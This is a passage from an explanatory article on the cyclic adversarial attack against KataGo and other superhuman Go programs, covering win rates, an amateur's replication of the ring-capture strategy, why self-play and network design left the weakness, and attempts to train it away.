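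So KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and was set to use. The objection still has some merit, because the flaw affects only the decision to stop playing, and almost everyone who wants KataGo to play well runs it with search. In response, Wang and colleagues fixed the flaw and attacked KataGo again.

Their patch prevents KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch made KataGo only slightly weaker in normal play. Without search, the patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one, and when both used 2,048 visits, it won 461 of 1,000.

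The patch also created a new weakness. In a *seki*, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses their stones. The patched KataGo sometimes has to play there because it isn't allowed to pass. An adversary that Wang and colleagues had started from an early KataGo network learned to win this way but lost to the unpatched program, so they tested their next attack on both versions.

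### The cyclic attack

Training against the patched program eventually produced the cyclic attack, in which the adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures it. At about 220 million training steps, this attack had not yet emerged, and the adversary was winning by leading KataGo to build a large group with few liberties, surrounded by single stones that KataGo could have captured at any time. This worked only against KataGo without search. From about 270 million steps the adversary mostly attacked rings, and towards the end of training, at around 500 million steps, it also began to beat KataGo when KataGo searched with thousands of visits.

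Suppose White has a few stones in an area that Black controls. Black surrounds them with stones that join up into a closed ring. White then surrounds the ring from the outside, so the black stones have enemies on both sides. Unless the black stones make two eyes, break out, or capture some of the white stones around them, White fills their liberties one at a time and captures the entire ring.

An expert on the team analysed a typical game, in which the adversary played White against the patched Latest with 1,600 visits. The adversary played poorly from the start, and KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20, in one quarter of the board, the adversary began to build a small group that a normal player would consider dead. Elsewhere it played close to the edge and left the centre to KataGo. The expert suspects that this helps the adversary later,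 because KataGo often doesn't answer moves in an area where it is already strong.

At move 74 the adversary began using its "dead" stones to surround KataGo's black stones in the top left, which took more than a hundred moves. The surrounded stones formed a ring, cut off from KataGo's other stones. KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin, with moves that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found, but it played elsewhere. After the adversary's move 189, KataGo could no longer save the ring or recover, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

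In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the capture. The mistake that decided the game usually came several moves earlier.

The adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap, so its games are rarely close. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, shows eight games against KataGo with ten million visits per move. The adversary won six by between 89.5 and 167.5 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. It also needs space, and on boards smaller than 12 × 12 it doesn't form rings or win.

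### How often the cyclic attack works

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches against Latest.

| Version of Latest | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| Unpatched | No search | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |
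| Unpatched | 1 million | 41 of 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 36 of 50 | 72% |

The results at 4,096 visits show that the attack doesn't depend on the patch. The win rates at one million and ten million visits are rough because each comes from only 50 games. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 69 to 91 per cent at one million visits and 58 to 84 per cent at ten million. They overlap so much that the true win rate may not have fallen.

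At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour to choose a single move on high-end consumer hardware. To finish the games, Wang and colleagues ran 1,024 search threads in parallel. This made KataGo somewhat weaker than it would have been with the same number of visits on one thread, but it was still far stronger than any human player in ordinary games.

More search makes KataGo harder to beat. The team's expert picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, each KataGo's last chance to win. With 1,600 visits, KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten, but with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight. The final adversary's traps are longer. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's decisive mistake came an average of about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves for the earlier version against KataGo at 1,600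 visits. The expert also took five positions from the final adversary's wins against KataGo at one million visits. Even with a billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary gained nothing from searching more than 600 visits per move, so it doesn't win by calculating further ahead than KataGo. Its losses also show its limits. In all ten lost games the expert examined, it had set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them it could have captured the ring but let KataGo save it, sometimes because its search predicted that KataGo would not respond to the danger, without accounting for KataGo's own search.

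Training the final adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 GPU, about 14 per cent of the computing used to train Latest. The true share may be lower, because Wang and colleagues could estimate only a minimum for KataGo. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's computing, won 94 per cent of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The final adversary played about one million training games, less than 2 per cent of KataGo's 57 million, but many of them required a lot of computing because KataGo was searching so heavily.

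An attack at this price is too expensive for most hobbyists but far cheaper than training a rival to KataGo. Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary against people to check that it wasn't simply better at Go than KataGo.

### Amateurs beat the program that beats KataGo

Tony Wang, one of the paper's two lead authors, is a novice at Go. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, records that he beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points with each colour.

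The team then let the public play the cyclic adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. It played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu. Amateur ranks rise from around 30 kyu for complete beginners to 1 kyu and then the dan ranks, so 17 kyu is a novice level. In these games the adversary predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo without search, which may have weakened its play. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary's attacks often fail even against other versions of KataGo.

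The results therefore form a cycle in which amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. Only KataGo's advantage over professionals was measured indirectly, because Latest never played them in these tests. Wang and colleagues started from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and used games between programs to place KataGo on the same scale. They estimate that Latest overtakes the best human player at around 128 visits per move and is more than 600 Elo points ahead at 512 visits, enough to win about 97 per cent of games. The estimate assumes transitivity, which is fairly safe here because none of the players in the comparison was an adversary.

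### Does the attack work on other programs?

Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic adversary against two other programs trained in AlphaZero's style, without any further training.

| Victim | Search per move | Games won by the adversary | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 visits | 8 of 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 rollouts | 5 of 142 | 3.5% |

These rates are low, but the adversary had never played either program, and its search still predicted their replies with KataGo's network. In an online comment, Tony Wang points out that a player who won 3.5 per cent of games against the world's top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3,245, enough for the world's top 250. The adversary plays at a novice level and should practically never win such games, but it won these by capturing rings. An adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would probably do much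 better, but the team didn't train one.

Wu already had a reason to expect that the flaw was widespread. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, started by RobertJasiek, Wu writes that in 2020 or 2021 he tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, MiniGo, and that all of them misjudged ring-shaped groups in the same way. Wang and colleagues didn't know this when they trained their adversary, and nobody knew that an opponent could create such groups reliably enough to win.

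The closest test of AlphaZero itself comes from Timbers and colleagues, who developed a similar attack at about the same time and used it against a private replica trained with DeepMind's original code. Their adversary won 90 per cent of its games when the replica played without search and 65 per cent when the replica used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimated the replica's strength at 800 visits in three ways, with results ranging from the world's top 300 to slightly better than the best human. AlphaZero's method is therefore vulnerable to this kind of attack, but these games did not test it at clearly superhuman strength.

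### A human player learns the attack

Kellin Pelrine, another of the paper's authors, is a strong amateur. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a February 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, compares his level to that of an international master in chess, well below a top professional. He studied the adversary's game records and then played without computer help.

Pelrine played 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and then the strongest program available on the server. He won 14. In the other game he also captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He then gave JBXKata005 head starts of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. A top professional with a nine-stone head start would be virtually certain to beat any opponent. Shin Jin-seo, a much stronger player than Pelrine, was given a two-stone head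 start in his 2026 match against KataGo and still lost one of the three games.

Pelrine also beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move when it was running a network called b18c384nbt-uec, which was probably at least as strong as Latest. He beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits too, and won six of nine games against it at 4,096.

In the game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine played White and had placed his inner group by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in the ring. By move 122 he had surrounded the ring. KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save its stones. In the nine-stone game, his encirclement had many holes at move 141. The program could easily have made a living group inside it or captured important white stones, but it did neither and resigned at move 227.

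The LessWrong post turns the method into a recipe:

1. Make a small group inside the program's territory, with barely enough room to live.
2. Let the program surround it, and loosely surround the program's stones in turn.
3. Start filling the liberties of the surrounding stones, even if a count suggests that the program would win the race to capture.
4. Answer the program's moves only when necessary, and tighten the encirclement while it plays elsewhere.

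Pelrine told reporters that the strategy was "not completely trivial" but not "super-difficult" to learn, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board*. According to the LessWrong post, most readers probably couldn't do it themselves. This may be too pessimistic, since a player in RobertJasiek's thread mentions that someone ranked only 5 kyu, an average club player, had reported success two months earlier. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

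Pelrine's results show that the weakness is general enough for a person to understand and apply in new positions, because no one could memorise thousands of exact move sequences. The adversary's own wins couldn't show this, since it could have been relying on such sequences that happen to confuse one network. Pelrine also didn't need access to the network of the program he was playing, so an attacker could develop a strategy on an open program and use it against a closed one.

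### Should such a program still be called superhuman?

Lee Sedol once called Go programs an "entity that cannot be defeated", a remark that CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) contrasts with Pelrine's win. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, still call the programs that their strategy beats "superhuman". Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Board*, write of "supposedly superhuman" Go programs in one sentence and "far superhuman AI systems" in the next.

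The LessWrong post argues against calling KataGo "superhuman". It argues that people win games by knowing things their opponents don't, and that the score of a match doesn't depend on where that knowledge came from. Someone who used a computer to find a flaw in one of chess champion Magnus Carlsen's favourite openings, and then beat him with it, would have beaten Carlsen. By the same reasoning, Pelrine beat KataGo, and a program that loses 14 of 15 games to an amateur isn't better than all humans.

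Several readers disagreed in the comments. One called the title misleading because people had not found the strategy themselves. It came from a training run that used 7 to 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own. In this reader's version of the Carlsen example, you find a winning line by querying a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times, and it is doubtful whether *you* are the one beating him. Another reader expected Carlsen to have an answer ready if someone attacked one of his openings. A third, in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, described KataGo at 100,000 visits as strongly superhuman "unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness".

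The critics had also argued that the flaw was specific to KataGo and was not evidence of a weakness in Go programs in general. The reader who argued this at greatest length withdrew the claim after Tony Wang described the results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

The comparison with Carlsen supports the post in one respect. Pelrine chose every move himself under normal playing conditions, and nobody would deny a human player a win for preparing well. But the comparison leaves out how unusual the preparation was. No one can make a copy of Carlsen and play a million games against it, and Carlsen would change his play after the first loss or two. The version of KataGo that Pelrine faced could not learn between games, so the same idea kept working.

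The two sides agree about what happened and differ mainly about what "superhuman" means. If it means stronger than the best people in ordinary games, KataGo qualifies, because professionals who play normal Go against it on even terms still lose. If it means that no person can beat the program consistently, the versions that Pelrine played in early 2023 did not qualify, because opponents who knew about the rings could do so. The first meaning is more useful for comparing programs with people, but many readers will assume the second.

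## Why did self-play leave the weakness in place?

KataGo's network badly misjudges large rings of stones, and self-play did little to correct this. Such rings rarely form when the program plays itself. When one does form, both copies make the same mistake, so neither is likely to attack the ring. The mistake is well documented, but it is less clear what the network computes when it evaluates a ring, and how much of the problem comes from self-play rather than from the network's design.

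### Why researchers expected self-play to produce robust programs

In self-play, any weakness that a program can find in itself makes it lose games, and training then corrects the weakness. Wang and colleagues expected this process to have removed most of KataGo's easily discovered flaws.

A mathematical result also gave reason to hope that self-play would remove weaknesses. In *fictitious play*, which George Brown described in 1951, players repeat a game many times, each choosing the best response to the mix of strategies the other has used so far. In a two-player zero-sum game, their mixes approach a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium strategy in such a game has an exploitability of 0.

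Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts with rock and plays against a copy of itself. When two moves are equally good, it picks the one it didn't just play.

| Round | Sign chosen | Rock, paper and scissors so far | Exploitability of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 0.17 |
| 12 | Paper | 4, 5, 3 | 0.08 |

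After 100 rounds, the exploitability of the mix has fallen to 0.01. But the guarantee covers only the mix. If the player stopped after round 12 and played paper from then on, its exploitability would be 1. A player that responds only to the latest choice cycles through rock, paper and scissors forever, and its current strategy never gets harder to beat.

In Go, unlike rock-paper-scissors, players take turns and see the whole board, so a perfect player wouldn't need to randomise and no opponent could exploit it. The cycle in which amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs therefore comes from KataGo's mistakes, and a program that played well enough would escape it.

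Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that such cycles should shrink as players improve. They compared real games to a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at the tip. Players of middling skill can form many kinds of cycle, but close to perfect play there are few different ways to play well, which leaves little room for cycles. On this view, as Wang and colleagues summarise it, self-play might cycle early in training, but results among programs as strong as KataGo should mostly be transitive.

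The cyclic attack is strong evidence that this argument doesn't apply to KataGo. The argument could still hold for players much closer to perfect play, since KataGo may be far from perfect. But the attack shows that a program's strength in ordinary games is a poor guide to how close it is to having no weaknesses.

Wang and colleagues also compared Latest, the strong KataGo network that was their main victim, with cp39, an early and much weaker one. Both networks were patched against the passing attack and played without search. The adversary's attack worked on Latest but transferred poorly to cp39. The team's Go expert found no sign that cp39 detected the threat. It played many defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the threatened group. Latest played fewer unnecessary defensive moves, which is normally better but left it more exposed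 to this attack.

### How real training departs from the theory

Fictitious play responds to the whole history of play and ends with a mix of strategies, whereas KataGo's training ends with a single network trained mostly on recent games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives the default formula for how much data KataGo keeps in use. Once training has produced 2.9 billion positions, the formula keeps about the latest 67 million, or 2.3 per cent. Keeping more old games would help against forgetting, but probably not against the cyclic attack, because no earlier version of KataGo had a strategy of building rings either.

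KataGo's training also never computes a best response. Its search looks for moves that improve on the network's own choices, using the same network to model the opponent. Wang and colleagues had to train a separate adversary to get closer to a best response, and ordinary self-play includes no such adversary.

The theory also assumes that a strategy specifies what to do in every possible position. KataGo's training games contained roughly 10<sup>10</sup> positions, a tiny fraction of those possible in Go. In the rest, the network has to generalise from what it has learned, with no guarantee that it does so correctly.

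Large rings are rare in self-play. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimates that they arise naturally in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games, not counting rings that are safe for other reasons. In professional play, a notable case occurs only every few years and is usually reported in the Go news. Mistakes this rare hardly affect the training loss. Under AlphaZero's formula, the largest possible value error for one position is 4 (the squared difference between a certain win and a loss). If the network made this error in 0.1 per cent of all positions, its average loss would rise by only 0.004.

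Self-play may even have reinforced the error. When a ring forms in a training game, both copies of the network rate it as safe, so the attacker doesn't fill its liberties and the defender doesn't protect it. The ring often survives to the end of the game, and the result appears to confirm the rating. The noise that KataGo adds to its priors during training can lead it to try one odd move, but capturing a ring usually takes several. Nobody has measured how often this happened in KataGo's training, but it follows from how the training works.

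### Evidence that KataGo misjudges the ring itself

KataGo predicts an almost certain win until shortly before it loses a ring. This doesn't prove that the network evaluates the ring incorrectly, because the adversary gives up so much of the board that KataGo would almost certainly beat any normal opponent from the same position.

Other features of Latest's estimates are harder to explain away. Wang and colleagues tracked its prediction error at 4,096 visits through the games it lost. The error was above its usual self-play level for most of the game and returned to near that level only 40 to 50 moves before the end. In some games the estimate swung wildly before settling on a loss. In one, it jumped up and down for more than 20 moves during a ko fight, while the adversary's estimate changed slowly.

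The clearest evidence comes from pairs of nearly identical positions. Wang and colleagues built a position with a complete ring, then swapped the colours of two stones to break it. The swap did not change the score, the best next moves, any group's liberties, or which groups were alive or dead. Many KataGo networks still evaluated the two boards very differently. The same happened with a position from a real game, where changing one stone's colour broke the ring and altered the score by at most one point.

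Wu found the same pattern in his own tests. When he edited a position to break the ring but kept the group inside it surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties lay on the inside or the outside. These results rule out several simpler explanations, such as a general difficulty with surrounded groups or with races to capture.

#### Where in the network the difference appears

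Each main layer of the Latest network produces 256 grids of numbers, called *channels*, with one number for each point on the board. Wang and colleagues also compared these numbers between positions with and without a complete ring. In layer 25, the two sets were fairly similar. In layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the entire board, although the positions differed by only one stone.

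The same channels stood out in the artificial position and in one from a real game, and more faintly in a position where the ring was safe. As a control, the team changed one stone in a position whose ring was already broken, and the channels did not stand out. The channels therefore respond to complete rings, at least in the few positions tested.

The channels in layer 26 may only pass on a mistake made a few layers earlier. Wang and colleagues compared Latest with a later network, cp580, which had trained on ring positions and judged some of them more accurately. The two networks processed a ring position almost identically up to about layer 11, and clear differences appeared from around layer 21. A stronger test would be to alter the layer 26 channels directly and check whether KataGo's evaluation improves. Wang and colleagues suggest these channels as a target for this kind of intervention.

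### How a network might miscount a ring

Wu's explanation starts with how slowly information spreads in a convolutional network. Information about a long group has to travel along it one point at a time, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. He suggests that the network learns to count a group's liberties by passing running totals along its stones.

In a row of five stones that touch 1, 0, 2, 0 and 1 liberties, the middle stone receives a total of 1 from each side. Adding its own 2 gives the correct count of 4. This method works for any group that contains no loop, because every message starts at an end of the group.

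Because a ring of stones has no ends, a message passed from stone to stone returns to where it started, and the liberties are counted again. In a ring of 20 stones with 6 liberties, the total is 6 after the message has gone round once, and 12 after it has gone round twice, which takes 40 steps. A group that is close to capture then looks very safe.

To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. Wu points out that programmers make the same mistake when they write code that explores connected points and forget to mark the ones already visited. Code without that step works on branching shapes but fails on loops. He thinks training settles on the simpler method because it gives the right answer in more than 99.9 per cent of natural games.

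The network can judge small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and the training data contain many of them. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu adds that even large rings are often alive. An eye is *false* if the opponent can cut off and capture some of the stones around it. In a ring, those stones may stay connected around the other side, so two eyes that would normally be false can keep the whole group alive. This shape is called a two-headed dragon. Treating every large ring as strong is therefore often correct, which further reduces the pressure to learn a better method.

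The LessWrong post argued that miscounting probably does not fully explain the weakness, because KataGo solves other problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his view, since KataGo handles those problems well but fails when a large ring is present.

Wu said he was more than 70 per cent confident in the general idea but had no direct confirmation. KataGo also has features that a simple message-passing account leaves out, including global pooling and inputs that mark stones with one, two or three liberties, though these liberty inputs help only when a ring is already close to capture. The experiments on broken rings fit the hypothesis well, but would also fit some other faulty method that fails on closed loops. Separate evidence supports the claim that rings are too rare in ordinary training. KataGo's estimates changed markedly within two months once a few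 tenths of a per cent of its training games began from ring positions.

### Why search doesn't correct the mistake

A search can make up for a poor evaluation if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture, where the rules remove the stones and no judgement is needed. But the search may not try a move with a very low prior for a long time, even if it is the only move that saves the game.

The selection rule shows how long this can take. KataGo gives an untried move a provisional value, the average value of the current position minus a deduction. Suppose this value is 0.2 below that of the search's favourite, on the scale from −1 to 1, and the untried move's prior is 0.0005. With *c* = 1.1, the untried move's bonus after *n* visits to the position is 1.1 × 0.0005 × √*n*. The bonus reaches 0.2 when √*n* is about 364, or after roughly 132,000 visits. The favourite also has a small bonus,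 which raises the number of visits needed to about 135,000.

These numbers are made up for illustration. In the table, the gap is always 0.2 and all earlier visits went to a favourite move with a prior of 0.6.

| Prior of the saving move | Visits before the search first tries it |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 30 |
| 0.5% | about 1,600 |
| 0.05% | about 135,000 |
| 0.005% | about 13 million |

These are visits to the position where the move is available. If that position is a few moves ahead and receives a tenth of the search's visits, the whole search needs ten times as many. In Wu's original training run, KataGo's longest searches used 1,000 visits, so in this example a training search would normally try only the move with a prior of 5 per cent, although root noise sometimes leads the search to try others.

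Wang and colleagues tested KataGo with more search in ten lost positions. It found a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000. We would expect this gradual improvement if the search reached the crucial moves late.

Finding the saving move too late can't explain every failure, though. In five other positions, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits. With a gap of 0.2, a search that large would try any root move with a prior above about 0.0006 per cent. So in at least some of these positions, KataGo had probably tried the right move and still chose a wrong one.

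The likely reason is that the search also misjudges the positions it reaches. Averaging many evaluations cancels their errors only if some are too high and others too low. In a game against the adversary, nearly all the positions the search reaches still contain the same ring. The network overrates the ring in each of them, so KataGo's averaged estimate is very stable but wrong.

The search gets reliable information only from lines that run all the way to the capture. In these lines, the opponent fills the ring's liberties, and KataGo's policy network gives such moves little probability if it treats the ring as safe. If a line includes four of these moves and each gets 5 per cent of the visits, only one search step in 160,000 reaches the end (0.05<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.000006), even if KataGo's own replies all follow the line. A few such results would hardly change the search's average evaluation.

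The length of the trap therefore matters. Wang and colleagues studied six positions from games KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, in which it lost the ring only three moves after the decisive mistake. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found the right move in five of them, and with 2.5 million it found the right move in the sixth. In a sample of 25 games that KataGo lost with ten million visits per move, every winning trap was at least five moves long.

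### Do other kinds of network have the same weakness?

If convolution caused the fault, a network that moves information differently might avoid it. *Transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, use *self-attention*, which lets each part of the input draw on any other part. A *vision transformer* applies this to images or, here, to a Go board, so information about one side of a ring can reach the other side in a single layer. When Wu proposed his hypothesis, he said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better, and that nobody he knew had tried one in Go.

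Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer through self-play, using much the same method as KataGo. Training took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 graphics processor, a few per cent of the computing used to train Latest. They estimate that at 32,768 visits per move, the program plays about as well as the strongest professionals. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, the program used 65,536 visits per move to beat the 7-dan professional Yilun Yang by 12 points and split two games with the 4-dan professional Ryan Li.

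The new program, a transformer, also lost to the cyclic attack. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78 per cent of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits per move. This extra training took less compute than training the transformer. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo and plays at a novice level, still won 2.5 per cent of games when the transformer used 512 visits per move. Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had beaten KataGo, also used the cyclic attack to win a game against the transformer at 65,536 visits per move.

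In one of the adversary's wins, the transformer completed the ring at move 248 and captured the adversary's stones inside it seven moves later. The capture would normally have made the ring safe, but the adversary built a new group in the empty space, and by move 283 the transformer could no longer save its stones.

The result shows that a program can have this weakness without a convolutional network, though convolution may still contribute to it. The transformer was weaker than KataGo at the same amount of search and had trained far less, so it may have had some weaknesses that longer training would remove. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. Part of Wu's hypothesis may also still be right, because a transformer could also learn a simplified way of counting liberties if its training games contained almost no rings.

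#### Mixing the two designs

Networks that combine convolution and transformers did better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues (2024) placed transformer blocks between convolutional ones. In 9 × 9 Go, their best mixed network won 60.8 per cent of its games against four small KataGo networks, compared with 54.6 per cent for a purely convolutional network and 39.9 per cent for a pure transformer. Convolution seems to help with local patterns, and a few transformer blocks help to connect distant parts of the board.

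For the full-sized board, Ju and colleagues trained two ten-block networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other had three transformer blocks. Each network then played the cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 prepared openings in which a ring was already on the board.

| | Convolutional network | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost to the adversary | 70.4% | 23.9% |
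| Error in judging who would own the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |

The mixed network did much better but still lost almost a quarter of its games. The error figures also suggest that it still evaluated rings poorly. They are squared errors on a scale from −1 (White will own the stones) to 1 (Black will), so a confident wrong prediction has an error of 4, and always predicting 0, for undecided, would give an error of 1. The mixed network was therefore confidently wrong less often, but on average its predictions were no better than always predicting 0.

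The adversary was not trained further against the mixed network. Further training against the pure transformer raised its win rate from a few per cent to 78 per cent (though at different search settings), so similar training against the mixed network would probably raise its win rate there above 24 per cent. The test is good evidence that a network's design affects how badly it misjudges rings, but weak evidence that the mixed design would withstand a determined attacker.

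### Ladders and other early blind spots

Before rings, self-play programs handled another simple pattern badly, the ladder. In a ladder, the defender has only one way to keep escaping and the attacker has only one way to keep threatening capture. The two sides zigzag across the board until the defender reaches friendly stones and escapes, or runs into the edge or enemy stones and is captured. A human beginner can follow this because there are almost no choices, but the outcome may depend on a single stone on the far side of the board, dozens of moves later.

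Wang and colleagues, drawing largely on discussions with Wu, report that many Go programs misjudge ladders even with thousands of search steps per move. KataGo avoids the problem because Wu wrote a separate routine that works out ladders and gives the network the answer as an input. Ju and colleagues tested how much networks learn about ladders without this help. They froze their two networks and trained a small additional output to predict whether the defender would escape. It was correct for 59 per cent of ladders with the convolutional network and 80 per cent with the mixed one. Half of the test ladders ended in escape, so guessing would have been correct about 50 per cent of the time.

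Ladders show that rarity is not the only cause of such blind spots. Ju and colleagues collected 1.66 million ladder patterns from their human games, so these networks had plenty of examples. In both ladders and rings, a correct judgement depends on following a long chain of stones or moves across the board. This is hard to learn for networks built from local steps, and search helps only if it follows the chain to its end.

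Programs also had trouble with the *flying dagger*, a very complicated corner opening in which a player must find several unusual moves. Wu fixed this in KataGo by adding a large collection of variations to its training. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was not trained on that collection and had the same weakness. In its first game against Ryan Li, it fell behind in this opening and lost. It won the second game after Li agreed to avoid the opening.

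In all these cases, KataGo improved because somebody noticed the weakness and taught it what self-play had not. Wu already knew that programs misjudged rings, but nobody addressed this in KataGo until the attack appeared.

### How much of the fault lies with self-play?

After their transformer failed, Tseng and colleagues concluded that the remaining possible causes were AlphaZero-style training and deep learning more generally. They consider self-play a likely cause, because playing only against an opponent that has the same strength and chooses moves in the same way gives a program little incentive to explore unusual strategies.

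Ju and colleagues' convolutional network complicates this explanation. It learned from human games and never played against itself, but it also assigned rings to the wrong side, often with high confidence. It was far weaker than KataGo, so some of its losses to the adversary may have come from ordinary mistakes. But a general lack of skill doesn't easily explain such a large error about who owns one kind of group. Large rings are also rare in human games, so a shortage of examples can probably cause this error even without self-play.

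Self-play still helps to explain why the flaw lasted so long in KataGo. Each new network learned to evaluate rings as its predecessor had and faced no opponent that would exploit the error, so tens of millions of extra games did not supply the missing examples. A human player who lost a large ring would remember the game, and others would copy the winning idea.

One reader in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argued that a poor network design and self-play could make each other worse. In a hypothetical example, a network that cannot recognise rings in general loses several in the top left corner and learns to be careful there. Its opponent then moves the trap to the top right, and the network learns to be careful there but forgets the first lesson. This could continue around the board indefinitely. Because the two problems can reinforce each other, evidence against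 either the network's design or self-play is not necessarily evidence in favour of the other.

To separate the two causes, researchers would need programs of the same strength and design that differ only in where their training games come from. Tseng and colleagues' transformer and Ju and colleagues' networks differ from KataGo in several ways, including strength and amount of training.

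## Can the weakness be trained away?

Training has so far removed the weakness only partly. *Adversarial training*, further training on attacks or positions taken from them, reliably stops an attack the trainers already know. But Tseng and colleagues tested repaired versions of KataGo, the latest from May 2024, and each one lost to a newly trained adversary. The repairs did make some attacks require more computation, and KataGo has changed considerably since those tests.

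### What would count as a repair

A program can stop losing to one adversary and still be easy to beat. Tseng and colleagues therefore define three standards of robustness.

A program is *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill could never take over for a few moves and reliably get a much better result. An observer who knows everything about the position chooses when the person takes over, because otherwise the person would have to know the program's flaws in advance. The person gets no hints about what will happen next. The better result must also be intentional. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which can remove the stones an adversary needs by accident, but they lose this protection as they improve.

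*Training-compute robustness* is the cost of producing a successful attacker:

robustness at level *p* = the least computing needed to train an adversary that wins at least 1 − *p* of its games

The adversary may use no more computing per move than the victim. At *p* = 0.25, for example, it has to win 75 per cent of its games. Experiments can only give an upper limit on robustness, because an attack that needs less training may exist. At *p* = 0.5, robustness can't exceed the computing used to train the victim, since repeating that training would produce an equal opponent. An attacker who could copy the victim's network would win half the games without any training, so this standard depends on the attacker's access. In these tests the attacker had grey-box access, as in the original attack.

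*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly the victim's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the victim is bad at using deeper search to correct the mistake the adversary exploits.

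### Starting training games from rings

From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of the self-play games in KataGo's training run started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. Both sides then play on as usual. If one side captures the ring, the result contradicts the network's confident estimate, and training corrects that estimate. Online players later found other ring shapes, and the share of games starting from special positions grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

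The defence took several hundred million training steps to greatly reduce the original adversary's win rate. The December 2023 network never lost to that adversary. But Wang and colleagues had already trained the adversary further against the May 2023 network, and it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, concludes that rings are harder to defend against than the passing attack.

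Tseng and colleagues then trained this adversary for several more months, regularly switching its opponent to the latest KataGo network. The adversary won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536. It nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, whereas the original attack had used more varied shapes. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had eliminated many of the other ways to win.

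In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary's games to KataGo's training. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped to 3 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, again starting from the one trained against the May 2023 network. It beat the May 2024 network in 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536, using larger, more elongated rings.

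The extra training for this last attack took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor. That is about 0.7 per cent of the computing used to train the May 2024 network, or 9 per cent if we include all the adversary's earlier training. Tseng and colleagues stopped while the adversary's win rate was still rising, because games against KataGo with heavy search had come to require a lot of computing.

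#### Could a person still do it?

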